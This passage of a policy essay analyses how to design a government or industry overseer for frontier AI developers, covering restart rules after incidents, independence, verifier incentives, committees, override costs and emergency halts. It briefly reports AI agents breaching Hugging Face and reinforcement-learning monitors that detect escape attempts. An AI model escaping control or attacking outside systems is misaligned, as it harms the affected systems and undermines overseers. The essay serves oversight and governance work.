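These sources can justify releasing developers at different times. If an incident does 10 times as much damage as a month's halt, one month of clean records from B through E lowers the probability to 33%, below the threshold of 44%, and the overseer can let them restart. If it does 20 times as much, the threshold is about 17%, and they would need three months of clean records. A should stay restricted until it has found the cause of the incident and shown that its fix works.

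When a pause ends should depend on evidence rather than a set date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety bars. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it tried its safeguards on smaller ones, and restarted a large run on August 28 after adding new requirements, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning after adding a monitor that can detect escape attempts, but kept some environments paused until staff could review them by hand. Restarting in stages is sensible, but both companies judged their own readiness, and an overseer would want someone outside the company to check it.

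The overseer should also record the reason for each restriction. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet its threshold for critical cyber capability, and *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model therefore needs stronger safeguards. Fixing the fault behind the Hugging Face attack wouldn't remove that need. Some measures also impose little enough burden to keep permanently. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

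For developers that have had no incident, tighter standards could expire after 30 days unless the overseer renews them and publishes its reasons. This limits the harm from a false alarm, but it also gives developers a deadline by which to lobby against renewal, and a government with a commitment problem may let the restrictions lapse because nobody is ready to comply. The overseer should therefore set the conditions for restarting before any incident, when no developer knows whether it will be in A's position or B's. Companies could file their own restart conditions in Mengesha's registry, next to the triggers for stopping.

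## Choosing the overseer and securing its independence

A legislature's cautious mandate can still lead to lenient standards if a president fires the overseer for applying it, or if developers choose and pay the people who judge them. For any proposal, it therefore helps to ask who appoints, pays and can dismiss the overseer, and who sets the standard.

### The forms on offer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, combines a public agency with licensed private verifiers. In the July version, the Secretary of Commerce appoints an Under Secretary for AI Security, who writes minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and decides which organizations may act as verifiers. A developer that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years must hire one of these verifiers.

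An applicant for a verifier's license submits its proposed tests and methods. To grant the license, the Under Secretary must find that these are adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. A licensed verifier reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The verifier judges whether the developer's safety framework and safeguards are good enough and whether the developer follows the framework, and it recommends fixes. The developer has two weeks to respond, and the verifier then has one week to judge the response. A separate annual audit also checks whether the developer follows its framework.

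The bill's definition of "good enough" contains no tilt. It accepts a model's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of 10 units and expected harm of 8 would pass, even if a safeguard costing 1 unit could cut the harm to 2. The public would want that safeguard, so the test is more lenient than an overseer without tilt would be, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements are stricter.

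The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, hoped for a hearing in November. On November 19 Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author, published an outline of a revised version, but she had not released the text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte hasn't endorsed the changes. The rules for verifiers could still change, and if the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

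Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body on July 14. He modeled it on FINRA, the private organization that polices US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that, under the proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

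Three days later, Bloomberg reported on a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, describes the proposed body as an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and says the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in late July. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be operating by the end of the year. Neither plan had produced a federal regulator by early December. Under September's voluntary accord, the companies instead hire external auditors themselves.

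Thomas fills in many details that these plans leave open. The industry body would write the rules and inspect developers. A government supervisor would approve the rules, hear appeals and step in if the body neglected its work. The SEC has experience supervising such bodies, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. Thomas would therefore build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's existing AI testing center.

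Evaluators can also work inside a developer, with access close to that of its own staff. They may notice problems a visiting auditor would miss, but they cannot themselves set a standard or stop a release. Their access can also be fragile. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies currently grant it at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models a company uses only internally. Embedding evaluators therefore makes most sense as a way for one of the other bodies to gather information.

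| Form | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who sets the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public agency, as in the FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Mostly taxpayers | The Secretary or the president | The agency, within the law |
| Industry-funded body, in Thomas's design | Developers elect the industry members; the board chooses the independent majority, with a veto for the supervisor | A levy on companies that supply computing power | Only the board | The body drafts, the supervisor approves |
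| Licensed verifier, as in the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer, by switching, or the agency, by revoking the license | The law and the agency, with room for the verifier's judgment |
| Embedded evaluator under a voluntary agreement | The developer and the evaluator's employer | Either, depending on the agreement | The developer, by ending access | Somebody else |

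### A president who can dismiss the overseer

In the United States, Congress can no longer give most regulators the job security that central bankers have. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal by the president (Sidley, *The End of the Independent Agency*). The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed such protection.

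President Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission over policy disagreements, although the law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, won in the district court, and the appeals court declined to suspend that ruling, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The Supreme Court then suspended it and took the case. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion.

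Roberts acknowledged that some offices, such as the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, don't carry executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that, in a separate and narrow ruling, the Court found that the administration had fired a Federal Reserve official without letting her argue her case. Congress would probably fail if it tried to protect an AI overseer's independence by describing it as a kind of central bank, because a body that writes binding safety rules, inspects companies and punishes violations looks much more like the Federal Trade Commission.

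The ruling has a limited effect on the FRONTIER Act because the bill does not make its Under Secretary independent. The ruling also does not affect state agencies or foreign regulators. New York's financial regulator, for example, answers to state officials.

Thomas thinks the ruling supports the industry-funded body, since the president can't remove the members of a private board. I think this is only partly right. The courts don't allow a private body's rules to take effect without government approval, so a supervisor that answers to the president could refuse every stricter standard the board proposed. Thomas would also let the supervisor request a rule by a deadline and write the rule itself if the board's response was inadequate. A determined president could use this power to relax a standard.

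However, the procedure would slow a president down. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons, invite public comment and face review in court. The delay could help with the commitment problem even if the president eventually won. If developers have a year to prepare and relaxing the standard takes 18 months, they can't count on relief before the deadline.

Political control can also make oversight suddenly stricter. Thomas writes that after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted them after informal negotiations. A developer that can't predict when controls will be imposed or lifted has little reason to prepare for a particular standard.

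### How much independence a tilt needs

As before, *L* and *M* are the weights that the public and the overseer give to development benefits relative to safety, so a smaller *M* means a more cautious overseer. Suppose that the final decision is a compromise in which the overseer's weight counts for a share *h* and the public's weight for the rest. The effective weight is then

*hM* + (1 − *h*)*L*.

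An overseer with a secure job and budget might have an *h* close to 1, and one that has to clear every decision with the president might have an *h* close to 0. To reach a target weight *W*, the legislature has to appoint someone with

*M* = (*W* − (1 − *h*)*L*)/*h*.

Nobody can have a weight below zero, so no appointment reaches the target if *h* is less than 1 − *W*/*L*. The table uses *L* = 1 and a target of 0.5, which is close to the best weight in the one-developer example.

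| Overseer's share of the decision, *h* | *M* needed | How heavily the overseer must weigh safety, compared with the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 2.7 times |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | It must care only about safety |
| Below 0.5 | None | No appointment is cautious enough |

If a legislature expects political interference, it is better to appoint a moderately cautious overseer and work on raising *h* than to compensate with an extremely cautious one. Nobody has measured *h* for an AI overseer, and it would change with every election. In the one-developer example, an overseer with *M* = 0.17 gives the public a loss of 1.74 if *h* is 0.6, as the legislature assumed. If the overseer turns out to be fully independent, the loss is 2.02, slightly worse than if the legislature had not sought extra caution. An overseer with *M* = 0.5 gives a loss of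 1.78 if *h* is 0.6 and 1.74 if the overseer is fully independent. The moderate appointment therefore increases the loss by only 0.04 if the overseer is weak and reduces it by 0.28 if the overseer is fully independent.

The formula also assumes that whoever opposes the overseer shares the public's preferences. Companies probably care more about development benefits than the public does. If the overseer must compromise with an industry with a weight of 2, it needs at least three-quarters of the influence over the decision, instead of half, to reach the same target. This is a reason to worry more about capture by developers than about ordinary pressure from elected officials, although companies often work through those officials.

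### Should developers choose their own referees?

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued for "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold to safety standards. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarizes the case for them. Legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules go out of date. In this view, private regulators are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods.

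Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make similar arguments. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, wants competing verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. A certifier that wants to keep its client then has a reason to be lenient. Nguyen and colleagues consider the closest precedent to be credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

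To deter lenient verifiers, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This threat is hard to make work. Suppose a verifier has *n* equally valuable clients. If it is strict with one, it loses that client with probability *s*. If it is lenient, it loses its license, and with it all *n* clients, with probability *p*. The verifier therefore expects to lose less by being lenient whenever *s* is greater than *np*.

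If a verifier that is strict with a client loses that client half the time, a verifier with five clients will be lenient unless the chance of losing its license for leniency is above 10%. For a verifier with one client, the threshold is 50%. There may be only about five developers large enough to need a verifier, so if several verifiers competed, each would have only one or two clients. Competition might improve their methods, but it would also weaken the main penalty for leniency, because a verifier with fewer clients loses less when it loses its license.

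A lenient verifier would be very unlikely to lose its license if the government discovered leniency only after a disaster. The FRONTIER Act helps because it lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to check earlier findings. If other verifiers rechecked one in five assessments and always caught leniency, that would deter a verifier with five clients, but not one with a single client.

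It would be more reliable for the Under Secretary to assign each developer a verifier for a fixed term and collect the fees. The verifier would then lose no income by being strict, so *s* would be zero and leniency would bring no financial gain. The government could still use private expertise, and verifiers could compete for assignments by proposing better tests. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, but it lets developers hire them. It bans results-based pay for the annual compliance auditors and leaves those rules to decide whether verifiers can be paid that way.

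The Institute prefers mandatory liability insurance because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. This is an advantage over relying on verifiers, because the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Supporters of immunity could reasonably answer that few organizations would accept the work if one catastrophe could bankrupt them.

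Insurance has a similar problem, because an insurer can't lose more than its capital. If a policy pays at most $5 billion and a catastrophe does $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 5% of the cost. A fault shared by several developers could also bring claims on all their policies at once. Developers would probably choose their insurers too, and an insurer that underestimated the danger would offer the lowest price. Insurance seems better suited to moderate accidents, which happen often enough for insurers to learn from, than to the rare disasters that a tilted mandate is meant to prevent.

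The disagreement is narrower than the labels suggest. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), also published by the Institute, calls the FRONTIER Act's predecessor the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judges that draft harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Connecticut may provide some evidence on verifiers. According to the Institute, the state has created a pilot scheme that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five of them. Their certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability.

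### Finding people with the right amount of caution

The appointing authority should begin by publishing the weight it wants the overseer to give to safety, so that legislators can debate the tilt before they debate candidates. It can then give every candidate the same set of hypothetical cases. Each case states the danger *R* and the cost of caution *C*, and the candidate chooses a strictness *s* between 0 and 1. The formula used earlier to separate tilt from strictness can be turned around to give the weight a candidate puts on safety, compared with the public:

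*sC* / ((1 − *s*)*R*).

If *R* equals *C* and a candidate chooses 0.67, she counts safety double. When the danger doubles, she should move to 0.80. If she stays at 0.67, her implied weight on safety falls to 1, and she may be attached to a particular standard instead of weighing harm consistently. The panel needs to state *R* in each case, because otherwise a candidate who merely believes that AI is more dangerous would appear more cautious. It can assess her beliefs separately by asking her to estimate the probability of several future incidents.

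Some of the cases given to candidates should involve compliance that unexpectedly becomes very expensive. A candidate who never grants relief weighs only safety, and appointing such an overseer can leave the public worse off than appointing one with no tilt toward safety.

Candidates can rehearse their answers, so past decisions that went against their own interests are better evidence. For example, a former safety manager might have delayed a profitable release against her employer's wishes, or a former drug regulator might have approved a useful product while critics demanded a ban. The panel should judge such decisions by what the candidate knew at the time. Judging them by their outcomes would favor lucky candidates and teach ambitious officials to fear blame.

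Expertise matters too, but Thomas thinks board members need judgment, political skill and experience of adversarial oversight more than academic distinction. Under Thomas's plan, the technical staff would draft the rules, so the board would mostly need people who can tell when a company is misleading it. Hassabis, by contrast, has suggested winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science.

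### Terms and votes

Even a good selection process will misjudge some appointees, but a committee reduces the resulting loss. Suppose the legislature wants *M* = 0.5, but any appointee's *M* could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. In the one-developer example, the average loss is 1.83 with a single appointee and 1.78 with a committee of five that votes by majority, because the median member decides the vote. The loss would be 1.74 if the legislature could pick *M* = 0.5 exactly, so the committee removes more than half of the extra loss from misjudging appointees. The benefit shrinks if one president chooses all five members for the same reasons.

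Staggered terms keep a one-term president from choosing a majority of the overseer's members only if the terms last longer than eight years. If terms last *T* years and end at regular intervals, a president who serves four years fills 4/*T* of the seats, which is 80% with five-year terms and 40% with ten-year terms. Even long terms now give little protection in a U.S. federal agency, since the president can fire the members. They would still help in other countries, in U.S. states that protect their officials from being fired, and on a private board.

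Thomas recommends staggered terms of more than four years for the industry body. Developers would elect the industry members, and the board would choose the independent ones. A candidate for an independent seat would need separate majorities of the industry members and the sitting independent members, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants developers to respect the independent members, but this rule also lets developers block anyone they consider too cautious. If they accepted only candidates with an *M* of at least 0.7, the board could be perfectly secure and still miss a target of 0.5.

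The independent members might push the other way. Walsh showed that a conservative central banker would choose an even more conservative successor, which suggests that independent members who help choose their successors could make the board steadily more cautious. The developers' veto might balance this tendency, but I wouldn't rely on it. It seems safer to have a panel outside both groups propose candidates, using the published weight as the standard, and to let developers comment but not veto.

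Small majorities also offer less protection than they seem to. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, so if the industry members vote together, they need only two public members to win. Nguyen and colleagues worry about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board moves away from public priorities. A stronger rule would let the board relax a standard only if a majority of the independent members agreed. Because this would make standards harder to relax than to tighten, it would bias the board toward caution, and the legislature would want to compensate by appointing slightly less cautious members.

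Industry members sometimes have reason to support strict rules. Thomas argues that developers want their rivals inspected, and that some company will usually gain from enforcement of any given rule. In Gan's model of the race, all the developers would be better off under a common rule that slowed them down. But neither argument covers rules that cost every developer money and mainly protect outsiders, and an independent majority matters most for those rules.

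### Money and careers

A legislature that votes on the overseer's budget every year can punish strict decisions without dismissing anyone, and so can developers that pay the overseer directly. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that supply computing power, with minimum and maximum rates set in the statute. The suppliers would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer would have much influence over the budget.

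Nguyen and colleagues go further and oppose using industry money to define what counts as safe. Companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment. They would also commit money and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. In my view, who controls the payment matters more than where the money comes from. A compulsory levy at a fixed rate gives companies little leverage, while a donation from a neutral foundation could stop at any time. Nguyen and colleagues' stricter rule may still be worthwhile if the public wouldn't trust standards the industry had paid for.

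Staff can also be lenient because they hope to work for a developer later. Nguyen and colleagues call for conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers that make evaluation a profession instead of a step toward a job at a frontier company. Keeping staff depends in large part on pay. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. An overseer that pays much less will mostly attract people who plan to leave.

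The limits on moving between the overseer and industry could include:

- Board members and senior staff sell any stake in a developer or its major suppliers before they start.
- New staff don't judge a former employer's models for two years.
- Staff who leave wait a year, on full pay, before joining a developer they have overseen.
- Employees on loan from developers may help draft tests, but they don't grade them or vote on standards.

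The exact periods are a matter of judgment. Few people can test frontier models well, and most of them work in the industry, so a five-year ban would protect independence but drive away the best applicants. Because this expertise is scarce, Thomas would also accept companies lending staff to the committees that draft rules.

### Would several overseers be safer than one?

One overseer can be wrong even if it is honest and independent. Suppose each of three overseers misses a serious danger 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it in only 0.8% of cases. But if they share a single judgment half the time, because they use the same tests or trust the same expert, all three miss it in about 10% of cases:

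0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104.

The result also depends on how their decisions combine. In the table, each overseer also wrongly rejects a safe model 10% of the time.

| Rule for approving a model | Dangerous model gets through: unrelated mistakes | Dangerous model gets through: half shared | Safe model blocked: unrelated mistakes | Safe model blocked: half shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
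| One overseer decides | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 10% | 27% | 19% |
| Two of three must approve | 10% | 15% | 3% | 6% |
| Any one approval is enough | 49% | 34% | 0.1% | 5% |

Requiring all three overseers to approve a model is safest, but it blocks many more useful models, much like tilting a single overseer further toward caution. A majority vote reduces both the number of dangerous models approved and the number of useful models blocked. If one approval is enough, three overseers are much worse than one, because a developer can keep asking until one of them says yes.

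Licensing several verifiers therefore doesn't by itself give a developer several checks. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer needs to hire only one. If a developer could learn how different verifiers were likely to rule before hiring one, the market would resemble the last row of the table. Assigning verifiers to developers, and occasionally getting a second opinion from a different verifier, would move the market toward the other rows.

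Separate verifiers may also share more than half of their judgments. The FRONTIER Act lets them subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, and they could all choose the same one, as four developers did when they chose Irregular. The shared testing equipment that Nguyen and colleagues recommend would make results comparable across developers, but every evaluator would miss any danger that the equipment couldn't detect. A reasonable compromise is to require every verifier to run the common tests and add tests that it designed itself. Applicants for a license have to name their subcontractors in advance, so the Under Secretary could see the overlap and refuse a plan that made it worse.

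State and foreign regulators already provide some second opinions. According to Broadband Breakfast, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on audits, incident reporting and transparency about risks. That would remove some of these second opinions. Trahan's revision would keep stronger state laws in place. Companies would face more paperwork, but a single captured or mistaken federal official would do less damage. The extra protection would be small if states simply accepted reports from the same federally licensed verifiers.

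## Limits on the overseer's power

An overseer that presidents and developers can't push aside is also hard to correct when it is wrong. If its mandate is cautious, it responds too weakly to large shocks and holds back some useful models even in ordinary years. It could also misuse its powers, for example by delaying the models of a company that has criticized it.

An overseer can have too much power even if it has behaved well so far. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) is mainly about rule by a superintelligent AI, but it first applies its tests to existing unelected bodies. One test comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that an institution dominates people if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if it never uses that capacity. Developers therefore need ways to contest decisions before anyone has proof of abuse. *Responsible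 Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration already regularly blocks frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. If so, developers can't tell whether a release was blocked for safety reasons or as punishment.

### An override that costs something

The classic answer to large shocks is Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In the model, the government appoints a conservative central banker but can overrule her if it accepts a fixed loss. The banker follows her own judgment in normal times, but in extreme cases she gives way just enough that overruling her isn't worth the loss, so the government never does it.

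In the one-developer model from the discussion of tilt, with *L* = 1, the government's extra loss from a standard it dislikes is the square of the gap between the overseer's leniency and the leniency the government wants at that moment. If overriding the overseer adds a loss of *c*, the government has no reason to do so as long as the gap is no more than √*c*.

Suppose that in nine years out of ten compliance is slightly cheaper than planned (*e* = 2/3), and in the tenth something goes badly wrong (*e* = −6). The variance is still 4, so the public's loss is still 2.00 without tilt, 1.73 with the best tilt and 1.50 under perfect commitment. The table shows what happens if the legislature keeps an override and appoints an overseer that weighs only safety.

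| Override cost *c* | Leniency in an ordinary year | Leniency in a bad year | Average leniency | Public's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 3.8 | 0.80 | 1.82 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.26 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1.79 |
| No override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |

When overriding the overseer costs the government 0.25, the overseer keeps to the standard in ordinary years and relaxes it a lot in the bad one. The public does better than with the best tilt alone, even though this overseer would be disastrous if the government couldn't override it. Below a cost of about 0.11, the government would step in even in ordinary years, so the overseer relaxes the standard every year and developers prepare less. At zero cost, the commitment problem returns completely, and the public does no better than with an overseer without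 tilt.

The gain is this large only because bad years are rare and clearly different from ordinary ones. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the loss with this overseer is about 1.74 even at the best override cost, which is no better than the best tilt without an override.

Shared shocks also lower the effective cost of an override, because the government incurs the cost once but relieves every developer covered by a common standard. If the same shock hits all five developers, a cost of 0.25 is 0.05 per developer. The overseer then yields in ordinary years too, and the loss per developer rises from 1.55 to 1.65. A legislature that expects shared shocks should make overriding a common standard harder than overriding one developer's.

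Overriding the overseer could require a recorded vote, published reasons and a waiting period. Nobody can set the difficulty of an override precisely. A president who can fire the overseer already has an easier way to get the same result, and so does an official who can apply pressure in private.

### A floor, a ceiling and the room between them

A legislature can also set a minimum and a maximum strictness and let the overseer choose between them. The minimum protects the public from a captured or frightened overseer, and the maximum from an overcautious one. For example, the law might allow strictness between 0.4 and 0.8 for an overseer that counts harm double in the strictness formula given at the start.

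| Danger relative to the cost of caution, *R*/*C* | Public's best choice | Overseer's choice without limits | Overseer's choice within the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The ceiling corrects the overseer's bias when the danger is four times the cost of caution, but leaves the public underprotected when it is ten times the cost. The floor makes outcomes worse when caution is unusually expensive. Fixed limits therefore work best where the legislature knows roughly how much conditions can change.

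*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of delegation that doesn't mention AI. An agent sees the circumstances and always prefers an action higher than the principal's ideal by a fixed amount *b*, on a scale where the ideal runs from 0 to 1. The principal doesn't know how likely any circumstance is, so she chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case error, measured as the squared distance between the action and her ideal.

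If the rule is a fixed set of permitted actions, the principal's best choice depends on *b*. When *b* is at most ½, full discretion is best and the worst error is *b*². When *b* is larger, it is best to allow only the action ½. Any fixed rule that lets the agent respond to circumstances exposes the principal to the agent's full bias in some circumstances, so a narrower floor and ceiling can't improve the worst-case guarantee. They can still improve the average result. As He and colleagues note, earlier work found that a simple range is best when the principal knows the probabilities and they satisfy a regularity condition.

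A random rule can do better than any fixed one. The best has a default action that is always available,

*a*₀ = *b*(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/*b*)),

followed by a band of forbidden actions up to at least 2*b* − *a*₀. Above that, the agent may get a range whose floor and ceiling the principal draws at random, and sometimes he gets only the default. The worst error falls to *a*₀².

If *b* is ½, the default is about 0.41 and the forbidden band runs from there to about 0.59. Without the band, the agent would always choose an action slightly above the default. The band forces him to either keep the default or move far from it, so he leaves it only when circumstances justify a much higher action. The lottery helps because an action that is always available will sometimes be exactly what the agent wants but far from what the principal wants.

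In this case, the worst error falls from 0.25 to 0.17. If *b* is 0.2, it falls only from 0.040 to 0.039, so a legislature that has appointed a moderately cautious overseer gains almost nothing from a lottery. The same rule works if the principal knows only that the bias is between zero and *b*, which is useful when she may have misjudged an appointee.

A legislature would have trouble defending a lottery to a developer that drew the stricter range, and a government with a commitment problem might rerun it. The forbidden band is easier to copy. It would let the overseer keep the baseline standard or impose a serious restriction, but nothing in between. That would rule out a narrow pause, which is usually the best response to a first incident, so the band makes more sense for permanent standards than for emergencies.

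*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about fixed rules. In its model, a regulator must set how one developer divides its computing power before knowing how safety research works. The regulator considers 13 possibilities for how it works and picks the constant division that minimizes the largest excess risk of catastrophe, relative to the risk under the choice it would have made had it known which possibility was true. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, this excess risk is at most 0.28 percentage points.

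The two papers disagree because information is worth different amounts in their models. In He and colleagues' model, every change in circumstances moves the best action by the same amount. In Gan's ten cases, what the regulator doesn't know changes how dangerous the outcome is but barely changes which division is best. Gan's model also has no biased official. But when safety work advances capability, knowing this in advance would let the regulator fit more of it within the budget, and the fixed rule can be 5.9 points worse at the paper's main budget.

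An overseer needs discretion mostly over questions whose answers would change its decision. A rule can have small regret and still leave a large risk. If the danger continues after development ends, Gan's chosen rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe in the scenario, and no rule he tested for comparison does much better.

### Who can order an emergency halt

A ceiling on ordinary standards is safer if someone can exceed it in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, ARI's blueprint and a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress each provide such a power. The table draws on the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, the blueprint, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

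| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | ARI's blueprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | A foreseeable, near-term risk of similar size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Senior officials named in the law |
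| Role of courts | Review after a final order | Approval before any halt | Approval to extend the order |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No period given in Baker Botts' summary | 72 hours, or longer while a court decides |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order before making a full finding, and without warning if there is no time to give it. The developer can ask for a hearing before the Secretary, who must show adequate evidence and decide within 30 days. Courts generally can't suspend the order until it becomes final. After that, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. A judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

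The Secretary holds this power, not the cautious overseer. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. This guards against an overseer that shuts down models too readily, but it also brings back the commitment problem for the most expensive decisions, because a Secretary who fears the cost of a halt can decline to make the finding.

Both bills try to stop officials from restricting a model by other means. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would be the only federal means of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would clash with the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber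 incident* (2026), that act would only require Homeland Security to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

Whether a judge should review a halt before or after it starts depends on how long each kind of mistake lasts. Suppose a suspected flaw, if real, gives a model a 20% chance of an incident in a month, and an incident does ten times as much damage as a month's halt. If the flaw is real, waiting a week for a judge does about as much expected damage as half a month's halt. If it isn't, halting first stops the model needlessly for about a quarter of a month, assuming a judge lifts the order after a week. Halting first is better if the flaw is at least 32% likely to be real. If a mistaken order lasts the full 45 days, the threshold rises to 75%.

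ARI's arrangement looks best on these numbers because it allows an immediate halt and involves a court within days. The 45-day order is easier to justify for much larger disasters. If an incident does 100 times as much damage as a month's halt, acting first is worthwhile even when the flaw is only 23% likely.

### Risks spread over several developers

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is better suited to a dangerous model at one company than to a weakness shared by five. It depends on whether one developer's activity could contribute to a disaster from "a single incident involving a frontier model". Suppose a flaw in a shared software package could let models at all five developers cause separate accidents, each doing $300 million of damage. The total would be $1.5 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold.

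If models from several developers took part in the same attack, the trigger could apply to each, because a model only has to contribute materially to the harm. A court might also read "a frontier model" to include several, since singular words in US statutes normally cover the plural. But the Secretary would still have to name each developer in an order and show that the developer's own activity presented an imminent risk, even if all the evidence came from one of them.

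An order under the Act also covers models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. This addresses one source of shared risk, but probably not across companies. An order binds the named developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so it would not seem to cover a rival that separately trained on the same outputs.

A better trigger would let the Secretary make one finding about a shared component, method or contractor, add up the expected harm across developers, and restrict the same activity at every developer that uses the shared element. The order should be narrower than a full halt and expire sooner, because a mistake would affect the whole industry.

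The law could also fix some of these triggers in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move past a preset level, so that nobody has to make the decision during a panic. A similar rule might automatically pause a type of test for three days when two developers report the same fault in it.

### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

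Without a deadline, a cautious overseer can block a model by never deciding. If there is a deadline, the rules must say what happens when the overseer misses it. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed mandatory government testing before release, but would let a developer release a model without penalty if the testers ran out of time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this would make the requirement weakest when the testers were busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

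Developers that race each other may well submit models at the same time. If the testers can finish two models in 30 days and receive five at once, three can be released untested after a 30-day deadline. One 30-day extension reduces the number of untested models to one. The law could also let the testers start with the most dangerous models, so that any model they miss is among the least dangerous. Automatically refusing models that haven't been tested by the deadline would prevent untested releases, but it would give the overseer a reason to work slowly.

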